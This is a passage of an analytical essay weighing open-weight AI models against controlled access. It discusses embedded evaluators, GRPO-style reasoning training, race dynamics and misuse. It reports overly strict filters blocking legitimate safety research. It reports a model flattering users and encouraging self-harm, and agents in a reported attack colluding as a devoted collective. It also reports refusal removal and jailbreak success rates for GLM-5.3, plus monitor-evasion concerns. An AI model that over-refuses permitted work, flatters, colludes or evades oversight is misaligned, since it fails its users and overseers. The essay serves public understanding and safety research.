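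Nobody could have learned any of this from published weights, which contain no record of how fast a company's research is going, how much compute it spends on experiments or what its staff do with unreleased models. As laboratories use AI to build AI, outsiders will have more questions of this kind, and they will need a different kind of access to answer them.

METR's access had limits too. Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

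Even so, readers learned more than Anthropic alone would have told them. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

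### Why the value might rise

Researchers who depend on a closed model can lose access to it suddenly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Any outside experiment on those models had to stop for 19 days, for reasons unrelated to the experimenters. A government can also ban new open releases, but no order could have taken weights away from everyone who had already downloaded them.

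Governments and companies are also more likely to intervene as models become more capable. Nardo recalls that before the Mythos models, the obvious way for an outside group to get access was to improve its security. But Anthropic first gave Mythos to organisations that protect critical software and infrastructure, regardless of how secure other applicants were, and soon afterwards US citizenship seemed to become the obstacle. A research group can't plan a two-year project when the conditions for access change every few months.

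Safeguards are the other growing problem. In the comments on Nardo's essay, one researcher reported that filters against hacking had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy AI, and that Fable's filters blocked more. A researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran into blocks while reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. One blocked question was whether the human brain is undertrained by the standards of AI models. A METR employee wrote that permanent safeguards on Fable would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. Another commenter reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research.

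These are anecdotes from the weeks around a launch, and they conflict. One user couldn't get help with small experimental models, while another used two million tokens on similar work without being blocked. But there is good reason to expect the problem to persist, because safety researchers ask how a model could deceive people, break into systems or help train its successor, and companies will have more reason to filter such questions as models get better at these things. A verification scheme can exempt known researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for cybersecurity, but the commenters knew of none for AI research. Researchers using open-weight models don't need an exemption, because they can remove or bypass the models' refusals.

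The short lag also helps, because if open models stay within about half a year of the public frontier, outsiders can soon dissect something close to whatever worries people today. Methods should hold up better than specific findings. A probe or auditing tool developed on this year's open model may work on next year's closed one after some adjustment, while a measured rate of misbehaviour probably won't carry over. But if laboratories' progress really has doubled in speed, they now improve their models as much in four months as they used to in eight. Open models would then resemble the frontier less and less, even if the lag stayed constant.

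Nardo's table also gives a rough idea of what open weights are worth as a fallback. In February 2029, an outsider with a public model three months behind the laboratories would have an uplift of 9. If that outsider lost access and had to use an open model six months behind, the uplift would fall to 3.3, which is a big loss but still much better than having no capable AI.

So open weights probably become less valuable for using AI, relative to what insiders have, at least while public models remain available. They lose less of their value for studying AI. How much of that research value developers could safely give up depends on whether researchers can do the same studies under a company's supervision.

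### Monitored access for ten thousand researchers

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay offers the most ambitious version of that alternative. It assumes that a lab that builds AGI will by default keep it secret for some months while using it to build something stronger. Kokotajlo guessed at the time that the public usually heard about a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. During that period, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the world's most capable AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to heed. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned AI that they believed was aligned.

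Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because it would intensify the race between developers, but came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. Secrecy might not work against the most important rival anyway. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo also came to worry more about the people who would control a secret AGI. The essay still rejects public weights, because terrorists could use them. It proposes three commitments that companies could make voluntarily and governments could then require:

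- Once models reach a set level on certain benchmarks, the company publishes its best internal scores on all the capabilities that matter.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get API access to every model the company still uses internally, under heavy monitoring, so that they can test the models and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, meaning a documented argument that it isn't endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Employees may criticise it openly without getting approval first.

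Kokotajlo estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. The number of researchers matters as much as the models they get. Six auditors can check what they thought of in advance, but ten thousand people with different training will try things nobody planned.

Commenters on the essay raised two main difficulties. The first is that published scores, employees' remarks and model access would all help rivals, including open-weight developers, by showing them which research directions work and letting them train on the model's answers. The second is that users could misuse the model. Defenders of the plan replied that ten thousand monitored users are far less dangerous than the whole public, and that people could read perhaps one transcript in a thousand with AI assistance. But monitoring is hardest for the most useful research, because when researchers look for dangerous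 behaviour using a model that doesn't refuse requests, their transcripts may look a lot like an attacker's.

The plan would also need more than a standard API. A laboratory could in principle let approved researchers fine-tune models and examine their internals on its own machines, though the researchers would have less freedom than if they had the weights. Kokotajlo's proposal doesn't specify this kind of access. One of Nardo's commenters expects such services to get cheaper to provide, because companies will want to depend less on trusting their own staff and will have to build secure internal tools anyway.

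Every additional user also gives thieves another target. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) worked with 39 experts to match types of access to their security risks and possible mitigations. In 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. The key worked only for public models. A company can cancel a stolen key within minutes, which it can't do with stolen weights.

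### What access researchers get now

No company offers anything close to Kokotajlo's plan. Companies usually let a few chosen organisations test a model shortly before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government's CAISI early access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). The UK's AISI has tested early versions of Anthropic's models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside evaluators of those models used an API set up so that Anthropic didn't store their tests.

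Companies usually choose the testers and have some control over what they publish. OpenAI lets testers publish detailed work after it reviews the text for confidentiality and accuracy. The access is mainly for testing, but METR also uses it, and the tokens companies provide, for its own research and engineering. So some outsiders already get a little of the help that Nardo wants many more to have.

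On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, so they can follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it. Earlier versions and training records can reveal when a problem began, even if the finished model hides it during tests. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research said companies should be able to say, for example, whether an AI ever tried to undermine its own safety training. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026) relays this from TechCrunch and adds that neither company would yet say whom it would admit, when, or what the evaluators could publish.

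On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders backed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for several evaluators at each company and openness about the terms of access. Evaluators were to have full editorial control, no payment that depended on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. The same day, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is an odd choice if independence is the main aim. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

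Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) next described the METR arrangement, which gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that it can require redactions. Both are true, and together these terms produced the heavily redacted November assessment, although METR had started that work before the pledge.

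OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because each group gets access for a defined project rather than the general access an employee has. The four include Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, and METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

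Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) argued that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Over four months, six of its staff will test four such claims at OpenAI, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. They can examine selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence but not unfavourable findings. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

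| Arrangement | Who chooses the researchers | What they can examine | What they may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | Nobody | The weights and internals of a finished model, indefinitely | Whatever they find |
| OpenAI's ordinary outside testing | OpenAI | Models before release | Detailed work, after OpenAI's review |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff | Its conclusions; Anthropic can redact the evidence |
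| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training data | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Kokotajlo's proposal | Companies, possibly under government rules | Every model in internal use, through a monitored API | Public criticism is the aim, but the terms are open |

For some questions, the embedded evaluators already have better access than any open release provides. For example, researchers can't tell from Kimi K3's weights whether an earlier version resisted its training. But at most a few dozen people do this work, on topics they agreed with the company, and other scientists can't check redacted evidence or repeat an experiment on a model they can't access. The evaluators' methods also come largely from research on open models. If developers stopped publishing weights now, controlled access would replace open weights fairly well for auditing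 particular companies, but very badly for the wider research field. A scheme on Kokotajlo's scale, with access to model internals, might replace much of what open weights provide for both.

The present arrangements are mostly voluntary, and a company could narrow them after an embarrassing report, but law is starting to change that. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. In the United States, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo outside audits from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developers will have to publish summaries, but they will commission the auditors themselves.

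## Capability research, faster progress and loss of control

Outsiders use open models to make AI both safer and more capable. Most people consider the capability gains a benefit today, because better models help with science, medicine and ordinary work. Near AGI, these gains could become harmful if they come faster than anyone learns to control the models.

### What others built on DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and kept the training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. DeepSeek published the weights and explained the main training steps.

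The central idea was reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check. The model attempts a maths problem several times, a program marks each final answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

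Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. For example, if two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns one point, the right attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Nobody has to grade the reasoning by hand, and GRPO doesn't need the second model that older algorithms train to predict rewards.

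An early version trained this way, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company addressed this by first fine-tuning the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applying reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model again, on reasoning and other kinds of writing, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

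DeepSeek did not release its training data or many of its settings, so other groups tried to work them out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys these attempts. Many groups copied a shortcut DeepSeek used for its own smaller models. They had R1 solve a large set of problems, kept the solutions that passed a check, and fine-tuned a smaller open model on them. The table compares some of the resulting 32-billion-parameter models on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

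| Dataset | Training examples | Score on the 2024 AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own (unpublished) | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Two outside teams matched DeepSeek's small model within a few months. Light-R1 needed only a tenth as many examples as DeepSeek, but its examples were all maths problems, while DeepSeek's also covered other subjects. None of these models was a copy of the full R1, which is about twenty times as large.

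Some of this work was very cheap. A commenter on the LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* (2025) gives the example of DeepScaleR, a tiny model that competed with frontier models at high-school maths after $4,500 of further training, but was "hilariously awful" at everything else. The commenter still found the low price alarming. Governments could in principle find and stop a training run that costs billions, because it needs a large building full of chips, but they can't police thousands of experiments as cheap as this one.

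Besides R1's weights, the teams needed DeepSeek's account of its method and a model to start from, usually one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. These had come out before R1 and became more useful because of it. When o1 appeared, Nesov (2024) warned in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* that although the open models of the day seemed incapable of dangerous thinking, better training methods might bring out much more from the same weights. A developer who judges a model safe to publish is therefore also assuming that future methods won't make it dangerous.

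### What open data adds

Fully open models support a different kind of capability research, which checks whether apparent progress is real. The Olmo 3 study, for example, traced inflated scores to reworded benchmark questions in the training data. The weights alone would not have shown which questions the model had already seen.

The same problem affects the work on R1. Zhang and colleagues looked at nine training sets, including DeepSeek's, and found that only the reports on Light-R1 and LIMO mentioned properly removing questions that also appear in popular benchmarks. Light-R1's developers were able to discover that part of MATH-500, a common benchmark, had leaked into several datasets because other teams had published their data. Nobody outside DeepSeek can run the same check on its 800,000 examples.

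Work like this probably does little to speed up the race to AGI, and it helps people see how close AGI is. Publishing a training method speeds up progress more directly. Most open-weight developers describe their methods to some extent but withhold their data.

### When faster progress becomes a cost

AI systems have started to do this research themselves. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can improve an open-weight model. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7% and beat every frontier agent tested. It also beat the human baseline, but needed a huge amount of computing power to do so. Once an open model can do this work well, anyone who downloads it will be able to use the model to improve itself, limited mainly by how many chips they have.

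The leading laboratories want to be the first to build AGI. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI within about two years. People would mostly read reports on experiments that AI systems had designed and run, so human oversight would shrink as the systems became more capable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this process has already begun and has made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is consistent with this. Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too simple to reveal much about how a dangerous AI would behave. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn more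 by studying them. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

If that is right, speeding up AI does more harm now than it did in 2023. A published method that brought AGI a month closer would have taken away a month of fairly unproductive safety work then, whereas now it would take away a month in which researchers could study models that already misbehave in revealing ways.

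### How openness could crowd out safety

Bostrom set out three ways in which openness about science and code could make the control problem harder to solve.

One concern is that openness leaves less time to prepare for advanced AI. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so more openness helps them less than it helps capability researchers. Suppose each kind of work would take another ten years. If openness cut the capability work to nine years and the safety work to nine and a half, advanced AI would arrive six months before the safety work was done. Governments and other institutions would also have less time to adapt. Bostrom considered this effect fairly weak, because a small increase in openness probably changes the speed of AI progress only a little. Faster progress might even help if advanced AI arrived in time to prevent some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

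Bostrom worried more about losing the option to pause. Some safety measures may depend on the details of the finished system, so that developers can't build them in advance. Bostrom imagines that designing, installing and testing such controls takes six months after the AI otherwise works. A leader who is nine months ahead can do this and still be three months ahead at the end. A leader who is four months ahead can't. A rival that skips the controls will have an equally capable system two months before the leader's safe one is ready. In general, if the control work takes *C* months and the leader's margin is *M*, a careless rival gets there first by

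*C* − *M* months

whenever *C* is larger than *M*. The leader then has to choose between skipping the work and letting someone less careful go first.

More rivals make this worse, because only one of them has to be careless. If each of *n* rivals has an independent chance *p* of going ahead without proper controls, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With *p* at 10%, this is 27% for three rivals and 65% for ten. Agreements to hold back also become harder to reach as the number of rivals grows.

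A close race also rules out safety measures that make an AI less useful. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could put up with that for a while and use the time to find a better method or get other countries to agree on limits, but one with a short lead would fall behind. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now favour a measure of this kind, calling for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). A company that observed such a limit alone would soon be selling a weaker product than its rivals.

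Openness could make the race calmer as well as closer if it convinced developers that they would share in the benefits even if they lost, because they would then have less reason to cut corners. But a policy that a company can reverse does little to reassure its rivals.

### How much room the leaders have now

The pauses that companies have promised are much shorter than Bostrom's six months. On 30 November 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece quotes the passage, in which Amodei admits that this is far shorter than the 60 days or more that the same essay discusses. The delay gives people some time to study a new model before it works on its successor. It should set Anthropic back by less than two weeks, since its researchers can carry on with older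 models in the meantime.

The leading laboratories' closest rivals are one another, not open developers. Open-weight models trail the public frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's estimate. If that gap were the leaders' only margin, a 14-day delay would use little of it, a 60-day delay would use half, and six months of control work would exceed it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. A pause by one laboratory would have this result even if nobody published weights.

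Open release would matter more if the leading American companies slowed down together. Amodei's plan includes such an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. The margin would then be their lead over the strongest developer outside the agreement, which at present is most likely a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Open models may be five to twelve months behind the best internal ones, which might leave just enough time for Bostrom's six months. The margin could be smaller, because Chinese companies also have unreleased models.

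Moonshot or DeepSeek could keep a model's weights private and still go on training the next one. Publishing the weights helps everyone else, but the aftermath of R1 suggests that this help has limits. R1's release let many groups build good small models, while the largest ones stayed with developers who could pay for the computing power. Scott Alexander, whose 2015 essay warned OpenAI against openness, has changed his mind for this reason. In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he explains that critics once expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. Now people can use an open model but can't improve on it the way a frontier laboratory can.

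"Can't improve on it" holds for training a new frontier model from scratch, but is a little too strong in general after DeepScaleR and Locus. Bostrom similarly wrote that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power and data will account for most of the remaining differences between developers. Openness can therefore add many nearly level competitors without letting any of them overtake the developer with the most chips. The risk to a leader who pauses comes mainly from the few rivals with both the knowledge and the hardware.

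Kokotajlo gives another reason to doubt that openness makes much difference. He argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the race is largely happening anyway, and that a serious slowdown needs an international agreement. This is a good reply to the fear that news of a breakthrough will make rivals try harder, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument holds even if everyone is already trying as hard as they can. A rival who learns how a breakthrough works, or gets a stronger model to build on, will move faster with the same effort.

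Kokotajlo maintains that distinction in his proposals, which keep the weights private. His more recent plan, "AI 2040", which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, relies on great openness between the United States and China about AI research to prevent a race and delay superintelligence. This openness would help each country check that the other had slowed down, which they couldn't do by downloading a finished model.

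### Whether open weights make loss of control more likely

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and nobody can reliably stop or correct it. Open release could make this more likely even if it had no effect on the race.

The most obvious reason is that an open model has many operators. A closed developer can switch off a misbehaving model everywhere it runs, but an open model runs on machines belonging to thousands of people, some of whom will monitor it carelessly or deliberately give it freedom. *It Is Untenable* makes this argument against AI 2027, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a company nearly or completely loses control of its AI. If a model's abilities frighten its developer one year, the post argues, there is no reason to stop worrying a year later, when an open model has the same abilities and many of its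 operators use no safeguards. The post assumed that open models lag closed ones by about a year, and the lag is now shorter.

Operators can also deliberately train an open model to ignore instructions to stop, or accidentally weaken its safety training through ordinary fine-tuning. The developer could not ensure that these altered copies stayed aligned, even if it had found a way to align the original model.

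Finally, Tse and colleagues warn that a fault in a popular base model, including an ability to evade monitoring, can spread to everything built on it and cause many failures at once. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. A closed model with a billion users poses a similar risk, but its developer can correct every copy in a day.

Despite this warning, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the list of risks in their November 2026 framework. They find "no substantial evidence" that the problem is worse with open release than with release through a company's own service, and they promise to add the risk if such evidence appears. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open weights and so has an interest in this conclusion. But the observation seems fair. The best-known incident so far, the July attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models during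 OpenAI's own tests. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds. According to the same framework, developers can't see what happens to an open model after release. If a copy in somebody's office misbehaved, the owner might not notice, and wouldn't have to tell anyone. Companies with closed models keep records of their models' behaviour and have outside investigators, so more of their incidents become known. Open models have also been weaker than closed ones for as long as both have existed, so the first serious loss of control is more likely to involve a closed model.

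In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest threat is an AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. In danielms's view, current open models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work alone for long enough to start this, and smaller laboratories lack the vast computing power that the research takes. Frontier laboratories have both the models and the chips, and danielms thinks their lead is probably growing. For these reasons, danielms wants governments to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights for that purpose. At the start of the post, danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models.

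The point about computing power is convincing as an account of where superintelligence would first appear, but it is less relevant to the damage an AI could do without improving itself. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet's computers. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. If both estimates held, people could first download models capable of this between about July 2027 and April 2028. Running such a swarm would still take a lot of hardware, but the swarm might get some of it by breaking into other people's computers.

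How bad this would be depends on what the frontier laboratories had done in the meantime. Alexander expects the takeover threat from open models to stay limited, because closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models are aligned, they will have that time to warn people, prepare defences and plan, and will still be stronger afterwards. In a similar answer to *It Is Untenable*, a co-author of AI 2027 suggested, without much confidence, that by the time an open model matched the frightening one, superintelligent systems with access to government surveillance would probably find and stop anyone who misused it.

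Both answers assume that the leaders have solved the control problem for their own systems, which Alexander concedes nobody currently knows how to do. They also rely on the same few months' lead that Bostrom's leader needs for control work. If aligning the closed model takes six months and the open models are six months behind, the aligned model has no time to prepare defences before the open models catch up. Such a defence is more plausible if the lead is longer or if alignment needs little extra time.

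### Whether many AIs would keep each other in check

Some people hope that wide release would reduce the risk, because if one AI escaped control, many others of similar ability could contain it. Bostrom thought this was a poor argument for openness.

Having many AIs doesn't mean that any of them will protect people. Modern humans competed with one another for thousands of years, and this did nothing to save the other human species living alongside them. The AIs could also interact in ways that nobody planned, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices briefly plunged. Even a stable balance might end if one AI, or a group of them, made a technological breakthrough. If a variety of AIs did help, a single careful developer might be better placed to create that variety, since it could make sure the AIs were evenly matched.

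Bostrom describes assumptions under which the hope would make sense. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI or alliance would be strong enough to seize control, and the AIs would compete to serve people much as companies compete for customers. Even then, someone would have to enforce the law against AIs more capable than any police force. Without that enforcement, Bostrom suggests, people might be in the position of the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which depended on picking a strong ally that went on to win.

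His objection about similarity has gained some support since 2016. AIs built from the same template may share the same flaw, and openness encourages developers to reuse one instead of designing their own. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective", and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The case shows that an AI surrounded by other AIs may find helpers among them, though not what rival AIs would do, since these agents came from one company and were working on related tasks. Thousands of systems descended from one open model could still be more alike than their separate owners suppose.

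## How the danger of misuse grows with capability

An AI that does exactly what its user wants can still do great harm if the user has harmful aims. A weak model gives such a person little that a search engine wouldn't, but a model that can break into a company's network on its own gives them an ability that used to take years to learn.

Some misuse doesn't need an advanced model. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The main worry about models near AGI is harms that only capable models make possible, above all cyberattacks and biological weapons.

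### Which protections survive release

Closed developers combine several protections, so one may catch what another misses. An October 2026 article by Newsroom America describes how Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can close the accounts of people who make such requests. Protections like these are not included when a developer releases a model's weights.

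| Protection | On the developer's service | After someone downloads the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | The user can switch them off |
| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | The developer can see and exclude users | The developer can do neither |
| Updates and withdrawal | One change reaches every user | Old copies keep working |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Part of the model | Stays, but further training can remove it |
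| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Part of the model | Stays, and is harder to undo |

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any open model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult.

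They also compare two OpenAI models to show what a developer loses when it can't withdraw a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

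The most detailed public evidence on hacking with an open model comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the company that made the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April because the model could build complex attacks by itself.

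*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a test in which models had to turn known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In another test, with 100 tasks on other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. The older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took full control.

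Anthropic interprets the step from zero to 4% as the crossing of a threshold. Abrupt steps are to be expected in long tasks, because one failure can ruin the whole attempt. If a model completes each of *n* steps with probability *p* and cannot retry, it completes the whole attack with probability

*pⁿ*

If a model completes each step of an attack with probability *p*, its chance of completing all 32 steps in AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" is 3% when *p* is 90%, 19% when it is 95% and 72% when it is 99%. Real models can retry, and some steps are much harder than others. But a fairly small gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does.

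A low success rate is also only partly reassuring, because an attacker can run the model again and may need only one success. In a separate session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's prices, this would have cost $20.40.

Fasano and colleagues then tried to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated setting. Three simple techniques, each tried 50 times per variant, worked between 64% and 100% of the time, while none of the attacks worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Vonk points out that two of the three are impossible through Claude's API, because they need control that Anthropic doesn't give its users. The difference in results is therefore partly due to how the two models are distributed, and it doesn't show that Anthropic is better than Z.ai at training a model to refuse.

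GLM-5.3 originally refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Permanently removing those refusals cost about $4,400 in computing, and the altered copy refused only 2% to 12% of such requests, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Altered versions were online within days of the model's release.

### Other tests of the same model

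Anthropic profits if customers distrust free rivals, so tests of GLM-5.3 by others are useful. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, the Chrome test, and the best American model scored 100%. On ExploitGym, a related test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

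The gap looks much larger in CAISI's figures than in Anthropic's. As Vonk explains, CAISI counts the best of three attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counts only complete attacks. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American score, whereas Anthropic compared it with a model from April. GLM-5.3 could nearly equal that model and still be well behind the leaders in September.

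Open models improved quickly in CAISI's tests too. CAISI had measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench earlier in the summer, already higher than GLM-5.2's score.

The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

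In Z.ai's own results, which Axios reported at the launch, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. By these figures, it compared better with those models at finding flaws, which defenders also need to do, than at exploiting them.

Organisations with different interests agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open models. The software blog jyn.dev had reached a similar view before Anthropic's report came out, and afterwards accepted Anthropic's warning despite the company's financial motive.

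### What attackers have done so far

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, replied to Anthropic that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

A lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence against an immediate disaster. A victim may never learn which model an attacker used, and when the model runs on the attacker's own machine, no company has a record of its use. Criminals also need time to build a new tool into their work.

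By the end of the month Lambert (2026) was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Even then, Lambert thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", because more people were finding and fixing flaws. Disclosing a flaw is often the first step towards repairing it, and doesn't mean that anyone has used it in an attack.

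On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

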